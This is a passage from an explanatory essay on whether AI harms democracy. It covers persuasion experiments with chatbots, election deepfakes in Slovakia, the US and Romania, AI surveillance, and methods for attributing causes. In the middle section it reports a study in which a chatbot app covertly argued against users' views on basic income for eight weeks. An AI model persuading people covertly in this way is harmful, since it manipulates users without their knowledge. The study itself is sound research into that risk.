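*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes on average with a model that had been told which side to argue, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's side, and those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. A month later, people who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

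Supplying facts worked better than any other tactic. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point, which gives little support to the idea that tailoring is the most significant thing AI adds to politics. Many of the models' claims were wrong. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use information and 78% otherwise. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive.

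Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A political party or foreign state could therefore build a persuasive model without a leading AI company's help or safeguards.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the *Nature* study in the same journal, reports that more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the candidate rose by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. In a separate test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was at least ten points. The effect was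 probably smaller for Harris and Trump because Americans had firmer views on them than on psychedelic drugs. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants according to Scientific American. Ratings there moved by ten points on average, according to the history site Brewminate. Across countries, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

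Changed opinions matter to an election only if people act on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked either to a model that urged them to sign one of eight real petitions or to one that discussed something neutral. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

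Across 15 versions of the chatbot, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a version changed opinions and how many petition signatures it won. With so few versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. But the two effects also occurred in different people, as the models shifted the opinions of participants who disagreed with the petition and won signatures mainly from those who already agreed. An election campaign wants both effects, since getting supporters to the polls can count as much as converting opponents.

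These experiments establish that chatbots can change opinions and prompt one cheap political act. They did not measure votes.

### From a paid conversation to an electorate

The researchers paid people to take part, and participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a summary from Nature Asia (2025). Voters at home can ignore a chatbot or never raise politics with it. The effect on an electorate is roughly a product:

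shift in the vote = share of voters who have the conversation × shift per conversation × share of the shift that lasts until polling day

The experiments measured the middle term and some of the last one. They set the share of people who had the conversation to 100% by design.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion in conversations with no assigned topic. The researchers built a chatbot app and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided 3,160 people at random. For the next eight weeks, some people's app argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Everyone else kept an unmodified app for the same period, and some of them then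 had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support in an imagined referendum | 1 point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (17 to 25) |

The hidden arguments rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never came across the subject, even though the topic comes up easily, users were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and new features nudged them towards economics. People who did receive an argument moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained case. Users of this chatbot also rated the app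 as more biased than the control group did, and they were less willing to keep using it.

The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect within minutes, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14, still well below the open conversation's 0.36. The chatbot's instructions were also deliberately mild. A company that retrained its model to persuade, or had it argue more forcefully, might persuade more people, at a greater risk of discovery.

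These figures allow a generous estimate of chatbots' effect on the US midterm elections of November 2026. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about those elections. If all of them had an open conversation as effective as the one about basic income, and every chatbot pushed the same way, the result would move by 8% of 21 points, or about 1.7 points. If 40% of the effect lasted until polling day, the shift would be about 0.7 points, which could decide a close race. But views of candidates are harder to change than views of basic income, and the effects of chatbots arguing for opposite sides would largely cancel out, so any real shift was probably far smaller.

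*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to the chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning. On those figures, a campaign that switched to chatbots would persuade 1.4 to 2.1 times as many people for the same money. That is a real advantage, though far from mass control of opinion. Like the field experiment, the paper concerns what voters think and does not measure effects on election results.

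### What election records show

The closest real parallel to the forged recordings in Ines and Tomas's republic comes from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread on Facebook in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs that AI had produced the voices. The recording appeared during the legally required pre-election silence, when the media could not cover the campaign normally. Robert Fico's party Smer beat Progressive Slovakia by 22.9% to 18.0%.

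Many people have cited Slovakia's 2023 election as the first that a deepfake decided. The gap between the top two parties was about 148,000 votes. To reverse their order, the fake recording would have had to move some 74,000 people, about 2.5% of voters, directly from one to the other in two days. That is a large shift, since Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising below one percentage point. A smaller effect could still have mattered, because one of Fico's coalition partners cleared the 5% threshold for seats by only about 18,000 votes. The results alone can't show whether the recording changed the outcome, because we don't know how people would have voted without it.

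*WIRED* kept a list of known uses of AI in the 2024 elections. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* reviews every case on the list and finds no intention to deceive in half of them. The researchers argue that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute, and that distribution is the main obstacle. Calvet-Bademunt, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, describes the best-known American case, in which automated calls using a clone of President Biden's voice told up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire not to vote. Calvet-Bademunt also cites the Alan Turing Institute, which found no significant evidence that AI had changed results in the British, French or European elections. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the AI-made claims that spread furthest in the US supported stories already in circulation, such as the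 false one about Haitian immigrants eating pets.

Such counts include only the cases somebody noticed. In Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, researchers at New York University say they built their own archive to cover smaller races, where AI might matter more, because the press had concentrated on deepfakes of national politicians.

In the few well-documented American races of 2025, the targets of AI content did well. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes a Republican in Virginia who debated an AI version of his opponent after she declined to appear, and who lost to her. In New York, Andrew Cuomo posted and then deleted a deepfake advertisement against the opponent who went on to beat him.

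By the 2026 midterms, AI had become an ordinary campaign tool. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, an American research group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 advertisements made or altered with AI. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. In October the project reported 220 advertisements and more than $137 million in spending, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project says these figures are too low because many states do not require labels. At more than $600,000 per advertisement, most of the money presumably bought airtime that campaigns would have bought anyway, so the total measures how far AI-made material has spread into normal advertising.

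According to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), a Republican group paid a six-figure sum for advertisements in which a fake James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, sang in a dress. Talarico won. After Republican losses across the country, Javaid (2026) concluded in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the advertisements had not swayed voters. The losses are weak evidence for this, because Republican sponsors had paid for 70% of the AI advertisements in the May count and voters were turning against the party that year. Talarico might have won by more without the fakes.

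Foreign governments also remained active. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation.

The records show that AI content is now common in campaigns, but not that it has changed a result. In a rare case, a Romanian court annulled an election after an operation that reportedly used AI.

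### Were the fears exaggerated?

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that fears about AI's effect on elections were exaggerated, because it is hard to persuade large numbers of people by any means. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choices in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on views of the candidates. Party loyalty and personal circumstances shape most votes long before voters see a deepfake. Simon and Altay also worry that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in elections and distract from older threats, such as barriers to voting and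 the intimidation of election officials.

People who worry about AI can accept all of this and still argue that counting single fakes misses slower damage to how voters learn about politics and how far they trust what they see. Bode and Groome report that Lia Merivaki, who studies election administration, considers the threat to that field systemic. Election officials regard public trust as their most valuable asset, and they can't control what AI generates about them. Xinhua cites a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. Groups on the left and right now advise candidates on how to influence what chatbots tell voters. Another slow harm is the habit of dismissing genuine evidence as fake, known as the "liar's dividend". The Atlantic Council (2024)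 describes people claiming that photographs of a large crowd at a Harris rally were fake, although thousands had attended.

The reply is plausible, and the 2024 results do not refute it, because a slow change would hardly show in one year's elections. It is also much harder to test, because AI search summaries reached most voters at about the same time, leaving few people to compare them with, and trust in elections was under pressure for many other reasons. Nobody has yet measured a structural effect of this kind on an election or an institution, which is a problem for Ines because the bet ends in 2030.

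### Surveillance and protest

The evidence that AI changes events, not just opinions, is stronger for repression. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and three co-authors compared almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with more than 9,000 episodes of unrest recorded in news reports. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after protests in their area. Comparing protest levels directly could give a misleading picture of whether the technology worked, because places that expect trouble may buy more of it and still have more protests. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not which cameras the police own. Where authorities had already bought more facial recognition, weather that favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

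This is evidence that the cameras affected an outcome, the number of protests. But it covers cameras from the 2010s in a country that was already an autocracy, and places that invested heavily in cameras may also have strengthened their police in other ways.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that prediction has a built-in weakness as a tool of control, because any system that scores people for risk needs a cut-off and real opponents are rare. In a city of a million people where 100 are planning a protest, a low cut-off might flag 90 of them along with 1% of everyone else. The police would have about 10,000 suspects, 99% of them innocent, and the innocent people and their families would have a new grievance. A high cut-off might flag only 100 innocent people but miss 60 of the planners. Better software would reduce both errors, but there would still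 be a trade-off between them. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that China alternates between low and high cut-offs, tightening control at sensitive moments and loosening it abruptly after a backlash.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the end of China's zero-Covid policy in December 2022, after nationwide protests. It illustrates the backlash well, but the protesters were objecting to rigid lockdowns, and a badly chosen cut-off in a predictive system was at most a small part of their complaint. They also assume that false alarms hurt the ruler, but some rulers may welcome them because arbitrary detentions frighten everyone else. They accept that surveillance can silence people and expose opponents in the short run, which is the period a question with a 2030 deadline covers. They give reasons to doubt that AI makes autocracies secure, but they don't measure its effect on how long autocracies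 last.

Democracies use similar tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six systems from conception to current use, using official documents, audits and investigative reporting.

| System | Country | Use | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read number plates in more than 6,000 cities | Expanding |
| Facial-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in public places | Expanding |
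| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Flagged possible welfare fraud in Amsterdam | Ended by the city after bias audits |
| Lavender | Israel | Recommended people in Gaza as military targets | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Combines data on Uyghurs in Xinjiang for the police | Expanding |
| Sfera | Russia | Takes payment by face in the Moscow metro, and finds protesters | Expanding |

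Sania and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that the features that enable repression did not differ sharply between democracies and autocracies. Police in several countries connected databases that had nothing to do with crime, and formal safeguards often did not work in practice. Officers who search Flock's records must log a reason, for example, but many entries are too vague to audit. According to investigative reports, Israeli analysts spent about 20 seconds checking each person Lavender recommended.

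The direct harm to political freedom is clearest in Moscow. By 2022 police had detained 141 people for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them, and some people who had protested before reported being arrested just before public holidays, when no protest had yet taken place. The arrests also bear on institutions, because a 2022 Russian law exempts the security services from the limits on biometric data. In the democracies, the comparison identifies powers that a future government could abuse, but there is little evidence so far that they have been used against political opponents. Sania and colleagues chose six cases of concern and left the forces that restrain such systems for later work, so their findings can't show how often these tools lead to repression. Amsterdam's decision to end SlimmeCheck suggests that some democratic checks still work.

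The Xinjiang platform would also test the wording of Ines and Tomas's bet. Its cameras use advanced computer vision to collect information, but investigators found that the platform uses simple fixed rules, not machine learning, to pick out people for the police to detain. Ines could call those detentions harm from AI, and Tomas could answer that the police wrote the rules.

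## How could a fall in democracy be traced to AI?

Whether AI "caused" the detentions in Xinjiang depends on what "caused" means, and so does the outcome of the bet about the republic. People commonly use the word in four ways.

| Meaning of "AI caused it" | What would have to be true in the invented republic |
|---|---|
| Necessary | Without AI, news sites would not need licences at the end of 2030 |
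| One contributor among several | The AI-made recordings were part of the combination of events that led to the licences |
| Faster or deeper | The licences were coming anyway, but later or in a milder form |
| A replaceable tool | Somebody used AI to do the damage and would have managed without it |

Tomas says the president's ambitions were a bigger cause than the recordings, which assumes that causes can be ranked. If the licences required both an ambitious president and a crisis, removing either one would have prevented them.

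A cause that only speeds up an event can still be necessary for it to happen by a deadline. Suppose the president would have licensed the press in 2033 even without any recordings. Over a period that runs past 2033, AI changed only the date. But without AI the press would still have been free on 31 December 2030, so Ines should win a bet with that deadline.

Attribution is harder when something else could have done the same damage. Without voice-cloning software, the foreign group might have hired an impersonator. Most people would still say that the software did the damage, just as they would say that a gun killed someone whose murderer also carried a knife. But a government deciding whether to restrict voice cloning needs to consider that a restriction would not have saved the election if the group had hired an impersonator instead.

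### Comparing countries

To estimate how a cause affected a country's score, researchers compare the country with similar ones that the cause did not reach. Suppose that in 2027 ten democracies allow AI-made voices and faces in campaign material, while ten similar ones ban them and enforce the ban. The figures in this example and later ones are invented unless the text names a source.

effect = change in exposed countries − change in unexposed countries

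If the average Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) falls from 0.70 to 0.64 in the first group and from 0.68 to 0.66 in the second, the effect is −0.06 − (−0.02), or −0.04. The subtraction removes the influence of anything that weakened democracy equally in both groups, such as a world recession. It relies on the assumption that both averages would have changed by the same amount without AI. Similar trends before 2027 would support that assumption but could not prove it.

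Measurement error in V-Dem's scores is a further problem. If each score has an uncertainty of 0.05 and the errors are unrelated, the estimate of −0.04 has a standard error of about 0.03, so it could easily be noise. An effect of that size would need about 24 countries in each group to be statistically significant, even if the groups differed in no other way.

When the question is about a single country, researchers can build a synthetic comparison country, a weighted mixture of others that matched the real one before the event. For the republic it might look like this:

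| | Weight | LDI for 2027 | LDI for 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Country B | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Country C | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Synthetic republic | | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Actual republic | | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The mixture fell by 0.03, which leaves about 0.08 of the republic's 0.11 fall to explain. The weights need to reproduce the republic's score over many earlier years, since a match in 2027 alone could be luck. Researchers then repeat the exercise for other countries where nothing unusual happened in 2028. If three of 30 have a gap at least as large, the republic's gap ranks fourth of 31, and it would rank that high by chance about 13% of the time.

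Even a convincing gap could not be attributed to AI alone, because it would reflect everything peculiar to the republic after 2027, including the recordings, the court's decision and the president's extra months in office. Separating their effects requires evidence from within the country.

### Following a chain of events

Political scientists call this process tracing. The researcher lists each step thought to link the cause to the outcome, then looks for evidence that would be likely if the step happened and unlikely if it did not. In the republic, the steps are that AI made the recordings, that the court cancelled the vote because of them, that the cancellation gave the president the opportunity to use emergency powers, and that the president would not otherwise have licensed the press.

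The last step is the one in dispute. Imagine that a journalist finds a finished draft of the licensing decree, dated a month before the recordings appeared. Such a draft might have an 80% chance of turning up if the president had planned the licences all along, and a 10% chance if the crisis prompted them. Bayes' rule shows how far this should move an open-minded reader:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if planned ÷ chance if not planned)

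If a plan and no plan were equally likely beforehand, the draft makes a plan eight times as likely as no plan, a probability of about 89%. Ines could reply that presidents draft many decrees they never dare to issue. In that case, the evidence suggests there was a plan but leaves open whether the president could have carried it out without a crisis.

The whole chain is also less likely to be true than any single step in it. If the four steps have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.50, each given the ones before it, the chain has a probability of 0.38. More evidence about the recordings would hardly help Ines, because nearly all the doubt is about the president. The method needs documents and witnesses, and governments can block access to both until long after 2030.

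### The attributable share

Epidemiologists can estimate what share of smokers' lung cancers would not have occurred without smoking, even though they cannot tell which individual cases smoking caused. Climate scientists apply the same formula to heatwaves by comparing climate model runs with and without the greenhouse gases that people have added.

attributable share = 1 − (probability without the cause ÷ probability with it)

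Suppose a country like the republic has a 10% chance of licensing its press within three years if nobody forges recordings, and a 40% chance if somebody does. The share is 1 − 0.10/0.40, or 75%. Among 100 such countries with forged recordings, 40 would license the press and about 10 would have done so anyway. If those figures were right and the republic were typical, Ines could say there was at least a 75% chance that the recordings were necessary.

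Shares for different causes don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose the same 40% would have been 2% under a president with no wish to control the press. The president's ambitions then have a share of 95%, while the recordings have a share of 75%. Tomas is right that the ambitions mattered more, but the recordings were still probably necessary, as Ines says.

The share of the risk attributable to AI also depends on how the outcome is defined. For example, AI might raise the chance of an LDI fall of at least 0.05 from 50% to 55%, making its share 9%, and raise the chance of a fall of at least 0.20 from 2% to 6%, making its share 67%. Climate scientists had a similar disagreement about the Russian heatwave of 2010. One group found that natural variation explained most of its intensity, while another found that warming had made such a record much more likely. Otto and colleagues showed in 2012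 that both findings could be true.

If a country is already in decline, the largest share of the risk of breakdown that could be due to AI can be small. Von Knebel cites a study in which only a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once autocratization had begun. If the risk of breakdown is 80% without AI, AI's share cannot exceed 20%, even if AI makes breakdown certain.

The hard part is estimating how likely a decline in democracy would have been without AI. For the equivalent estimate, epidemiologists can study large numbers of non-smokers, and climate scientists can use the physics of the atmosphere. The nearest substitute for democracy is a statistical model, like those behind V-Forecast, trained on data from before AI spread. If more declines occurred than the model forecast, the excess would include the effects of AI and of everything else that had changed.

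### Why AI is a hard case

The effects of social media were easier to study than those of AI are now, because 3G mobile networks, which were fast enough for video, reached different regions in different years. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) used this variation to study 116 countries and found that approval of the government fell as 3G coverage grew, but only where the internet was uncensored. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and anti-establishment parties gained them. Even these results are hard to count as damage to democracy, because 3G also made people more aware of real corruption.

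Experiments on individuals gave mixed results too. Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the platform for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and those who left became less polarized but also knew less about the news. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed almost 500 studies and found that digital media use was linked to higher political participation, but also to lower trust and more polarization. Despite this work, researchers have no agreed estimate of how much social media has lowered any country's score on a democracy index.

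Most countries got chatbots within months of each other, so researchers can't compare countries that got them early with countries that got them late. The countries that kept them out were mostly autocracies, which are poor comparisons for democracies. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, but only for about four weeks, which is far too short for any effect to show up in a yearly democracy score.

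Exposure is also hard to measure. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a workshop where investigators and researchers discussed seven feared harms. For six of them, a study would first have to detect which material AI had made. People are getting worse at spotting it as quality improves, software detectors vary in reliability, and anyone can remove or fake a watermark. Random errors in measured exposure usually make an effect look smaller than it is. If only 40% of the variation in an exposure measure is real, a true effect of −0.05 will appear as about −0.02.

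Causation can also run the other way, from repression to AI. *AI-tocracy* found that Chinese local authorities bought more facial recognition after protests, and a government that already harasses its opponents has more use for such software than one that doesn't. A simple comparison would then show that countries with more AI surveillance are less free, even if the surveillance had no effect. The paper got round this problem by using changes in protest caused by the weather, but nobody has an equally good method for comparing whole countries.

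Other causes of democratic decline are larger than AI. They are also older, since the worldwide decline began before chatbots. Steep falls are too rare for a count up to 2030 to reveal a moderate effect of AI. At the historical rate, only about 1.3 one-year LDI falls of more than 0.18 would occur worldwide in five years, compared with about 2.5 if AI doubled the risk.

Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI. More than a third raised concerns about democratic decision-making, but only nine claimed to measure any impact, all through one-off surveys or laboratory experiments. The persuasion experiments published since then are much better, but they measure people's opinions, not institutions. Lai and colleagues recommend that researchers decide how to detect AI content, what baseline to use, whether the system is controlled or sprawling,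 and how to account for other influences. A democracy is an extremely sprawling system, unlike a hospital that logs its use of AI.

They suggest studying something narrower, such as voter suppression, which is illegal in the United States and therefore leaves official records. Suppose that 150,000 people in a county plan to vote and 3% of them receive a call in a cloned voice giving the wrong polling place. If 75% of similar people who got no call vote, but only 60% of those who did, the calls prevented about 675 votes (4,500 × 0.15). A court could check this count of harm if investigators can establish that AI made the voice. The count still wouldn't show whether a human caller would have prevented as many votes.

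### The American decline of 2025

V-Dem mainly attributes the fall in the US score to the concentration of power in the presidency. Much of this, such as pardoning rioters and suing newspapers, did not require AI, and AI has no obvious connection to Congress's reluctance to investigate the executive. Under V-Dem's formula, the drop in the score for legislative constraints would by itself have lowered the LDI by about 0.05, out of a total fall of 0.18.

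AI could have played a larger part in the treatment of civil servants and critics. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media posts and cancel the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas. ProPublica reported that June that an engineer at DOGE, the government's cost-cutting office, had used a language model to mark Veterans Affairs contracts for possible cancellation. Both are examples of AI in government, but linking them to a weaker democracy would require several more records.

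| Claim | Record that would support it |
|---|---|
| Officials acted on what the AI produced | Dated outputs and search logs that match individual decisions |
| AI made the action faster or larger | Offices with the tool did more than similar offices without it, starting when they received it |
| The action would not have happened without AI | Staff had refused or could not cope, and no other method was available |
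| The action weakened democracy | The experts rating the matching V-Dem indicator gave the action as a reason |

The visa cases show why the third row matters. At a trial in July 2025, an immigration official testified that many, perhaps most, of the protesters' names that a government team had reviewed came from Canary Mission, a private website that lists people it accuses of hostility to Israel. Because the team had another source of names, AI looks more like a replaceable tool in those cases. However, no office could read hundreds of thousands of accounts by hand. Evidence that students stopped speaking out because they expected AI to scan their accounts would strengthen the case that AI did something new.

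The contract case fits the "faster" meaning better. The administration had already decided on deep cuts, and a model could sort contracts in days. To show that speed weakened a check on the president, someone would need evidence that a slower review would have given Congress, the courts or the department's own staff time to stop particular cuts.

Some of the records may not exist. Flock's search logs, for example, are vague, and Sania and colleagues found that federal agencies can get round state limits on Flock's number-plate data through informal arrangements with local users. V-Dem does not publish the events behind its experts' ratings, so the last row of the table would usually be impossible to fill in. The known cases support the claim that the executive used AI as a tool in 2025, and perhaps that AI sped up some decisions. They do not show that the US score would have been higher without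 it.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, was polling below 1% about three weeks before the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. He came first with 22.94%. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence notes, and on 6 December the court's nine judges unanimously annulled the whole election.

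In *Hotărârea nr.32* (2024), the Constitutional Court of Romania mentions AI three times, apart from citing a declaration with AI in its title. One mention reports an allegation in the intelligence notes that voters were manipulated through the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI. The other two state general principles, that the use of AI matters to equality between candidates and that it must be transparent. People often cite the ruling as a finding that AI had corrupted an election, but its text is more cautious.

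The judges themselves found that one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion that evaded electoral law and from the abuse of social media platforms' algorithms. His campaign material lacked the required labels, and he had declared a budget of zero. The judges also wrote that his exposure had reduced other candidates' online exposure in direct proportion, but gave no figures. They named no AI system or platform, and they did not estimate how many votes had changed or who would otherwise have reached the second round.

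Later summaries of the Romanian court's ruling were less careful. *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), from the European Court of Human Rights, describes the Romanian court as having held that one candidate's manipulative use of digital technologies and AI created a clear inequality, but the Romanian judges had written only of a candidate who manipulated "digital technologies". *Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025) also presents the improper use of AI as a finding of the court, and IFES refers to the impact of an "extensive deployment" of AI. Someone who resolved a forecasting question from these summaries could reach a different answer from someone who had read the ruling.

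### What the intelligence services alleged

The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) claims that a coordinated campaign, mostly on TikTok, "managed to ensure" Georgescu's first place, but it does not mention AI. The service described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote, a Telegram channel that told supporters which hashtags and emoji to post, and influencers who did not label paid content. According to TikTok, one user paid $381,000 in a month to accounts promoting Georgescu.

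The evidence for that claim is mostly that Georgescu's support in polls rose as the campaign grew, from under 1% to 6.2% and then 10.6%. Polls can miss late deciders and undercount supporters of outsiders, so the jump to 22.94% on election day reflects both real gains and polling error. The service did not estimate how Georgescu would have done on his message alone.

The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) does not mention AI either. It reports that TikTok considered the accounts to be basically coordinated volunteers, and that the analysis found no bot farms on the platform. *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, a 2025 paper that lists Romania among the confirmed risks of AI, nevertheless calls the 25,000 accounts bots. Fake accounts did exist, and TikTok later reported removing six covert networks aimed at Romanians,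 according to InfoRadar (2025), a website of the Romanian defence ministry. The largest had more than 27,000 accounts, and TikTok removed it only after the first round. But a fake account doesn't necessarily use AI, since a person can run it.

The Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) discusses AI as a method that Russia uses in elections generally and could use to send Romanians personally tailored propaganda. The service did not connect AI to Georgescu's campaign.

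The strongest link to AI may be TikTok's feed, which helped to spread the campaign. If "AI" means only systems that generate content, very little connects it to the campaign. Even if feeds count as AI, the feed was one contributor alongside money, influencers and volunteers, and the campaign might have done nearly as well on another platform.

### Is an official finding good evidence of cause?

A court ruling can require less proof than a causal claim does. The Venice Commission advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, and its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) states that a court must show convincingly that the result could have been different without the irregularities. Requiring proof that the result was in fact affected would set "too high a hurdle". National standards vary. The commission lists Romania among the countries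 that seem to require an effect to be more likely than not, while Austria's court requires only a possible influence.

This is a sensible rule for protecting elections. If judges had to prove an effect on votes, they could almost never act against illegal campaigning, because, as the commission notes, that effect cannot easily be quantified. But under this rule an annulment can be legally correct even if the irregularities changed nothing, so the ruling establishes only that manipulation could have decided the first round.

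The Venice Commission thinks that decisions to annul an election should state the violations and evidence precisely and must not rely solely on classified intelligence. The Romanian intelligence notes were public by the time of the ruling, but *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a study of researchers' access to platform data, finds that the agencies did not make clear how they had investigated TikTok. Outside researchers could only collect data themselves or use third-party tools.

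Several later documents appear to confirm the story but add no independent evidence. VIGINUM (2025), the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, relied mainly on open sources and other people's analyses, including the declassified notes. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint without examining the evidence, because the convention's right to free elections covers only legislative elections. Counting these documents as separate official findings would be like counting V-Dem's ratings again when International IDEA republishes them.

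Platform data could be a better check. The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok over the election. Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026) reports that the chair of a European Parliament committee was still urging the Commission to publish the results in September 2026. The data could show how many people saw the campaign and how much the feed favoured it, though not how those people would otherwise have voted.

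On 27 November 2026, President Nicușor Dan said that Russian influence was not the court's reason for annulling the election (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference* (ACTMedia, 2026) paraphrases him as adding that this was a strictly legal point and did not mean that Russia had not tried to manipulate the vote.

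The ruling is much better evidence of why the judges cancelled the election than of any effect on the votes, because it gives their reasons, which include the abuse of platform algorithms. For a question about damage to democratic norms, those reasons may matter more than the votes. Ines counts the cancelled election itself as harm, so to connect it to AI she needs to show only that the judges acted because of what AI had done or what they believed it had done. A mistaken allegation about AI could therefore lead judges to cancel an election in which nobody had used it.

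## How have forecasters asked about AI and democracy?

The Romanian judges could cancel an election without showing how many votes AI had changed. People who write forecasting questions about AI and democracy also lack that evidence. Most have either let one person judge whether AI was the cause or asked about something easier to observe.

### A "significant impact" on an election

One user of Manifold, a website where people write questions and bet play money on the answers, posted *Will AI have a significant impact on a national (general) election*. The question covers members of the OECD, which are mostly rich democracies, and has a deadline of 1 January 2028. Any one of four findings would be enough for a yes, and the market price implied an 82% chance of that outcome.

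| Ground for a yes | Would it be damage? |
|---|---|
| A noticeable change in voters' behaviour, perceptions or decisions, attributable to AI | Not if voters were better informed |
| AI played a decisive role in the outcome | Probably, if it worked by deception |
| AI's analysis or advice led to substantial policy changes or election reforms | Not if the reforms were good |
| AI-driven campaigns significantly increased polarization | Probably |

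One such finding in any of nearly forty countries would be enough, so 82% is not surprising. A country that improved its voting process on a chatbot's advice would also count, which means the figure is not the probability of harm.

The criteria can also conflict. The question's creator gives a swing of 5% to 10% or more as an example of a large enough effect on voters. In Slovakia, an OECD member, a fake recording would have needed to move about 2.5% of voters to reverse the order of the top two parties. A shift of that size would have been decisive under the second ground but smaller than the suggested range.

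The question's creator will decide the answer from public reports by governments, electoral commissions or independent experts, and plans to make a small bet on it. Some of those reports could be wrong, as several summaries of the Romanian ruling were. Romania was not an OECD member in 2024, so those errors did not affect this question.

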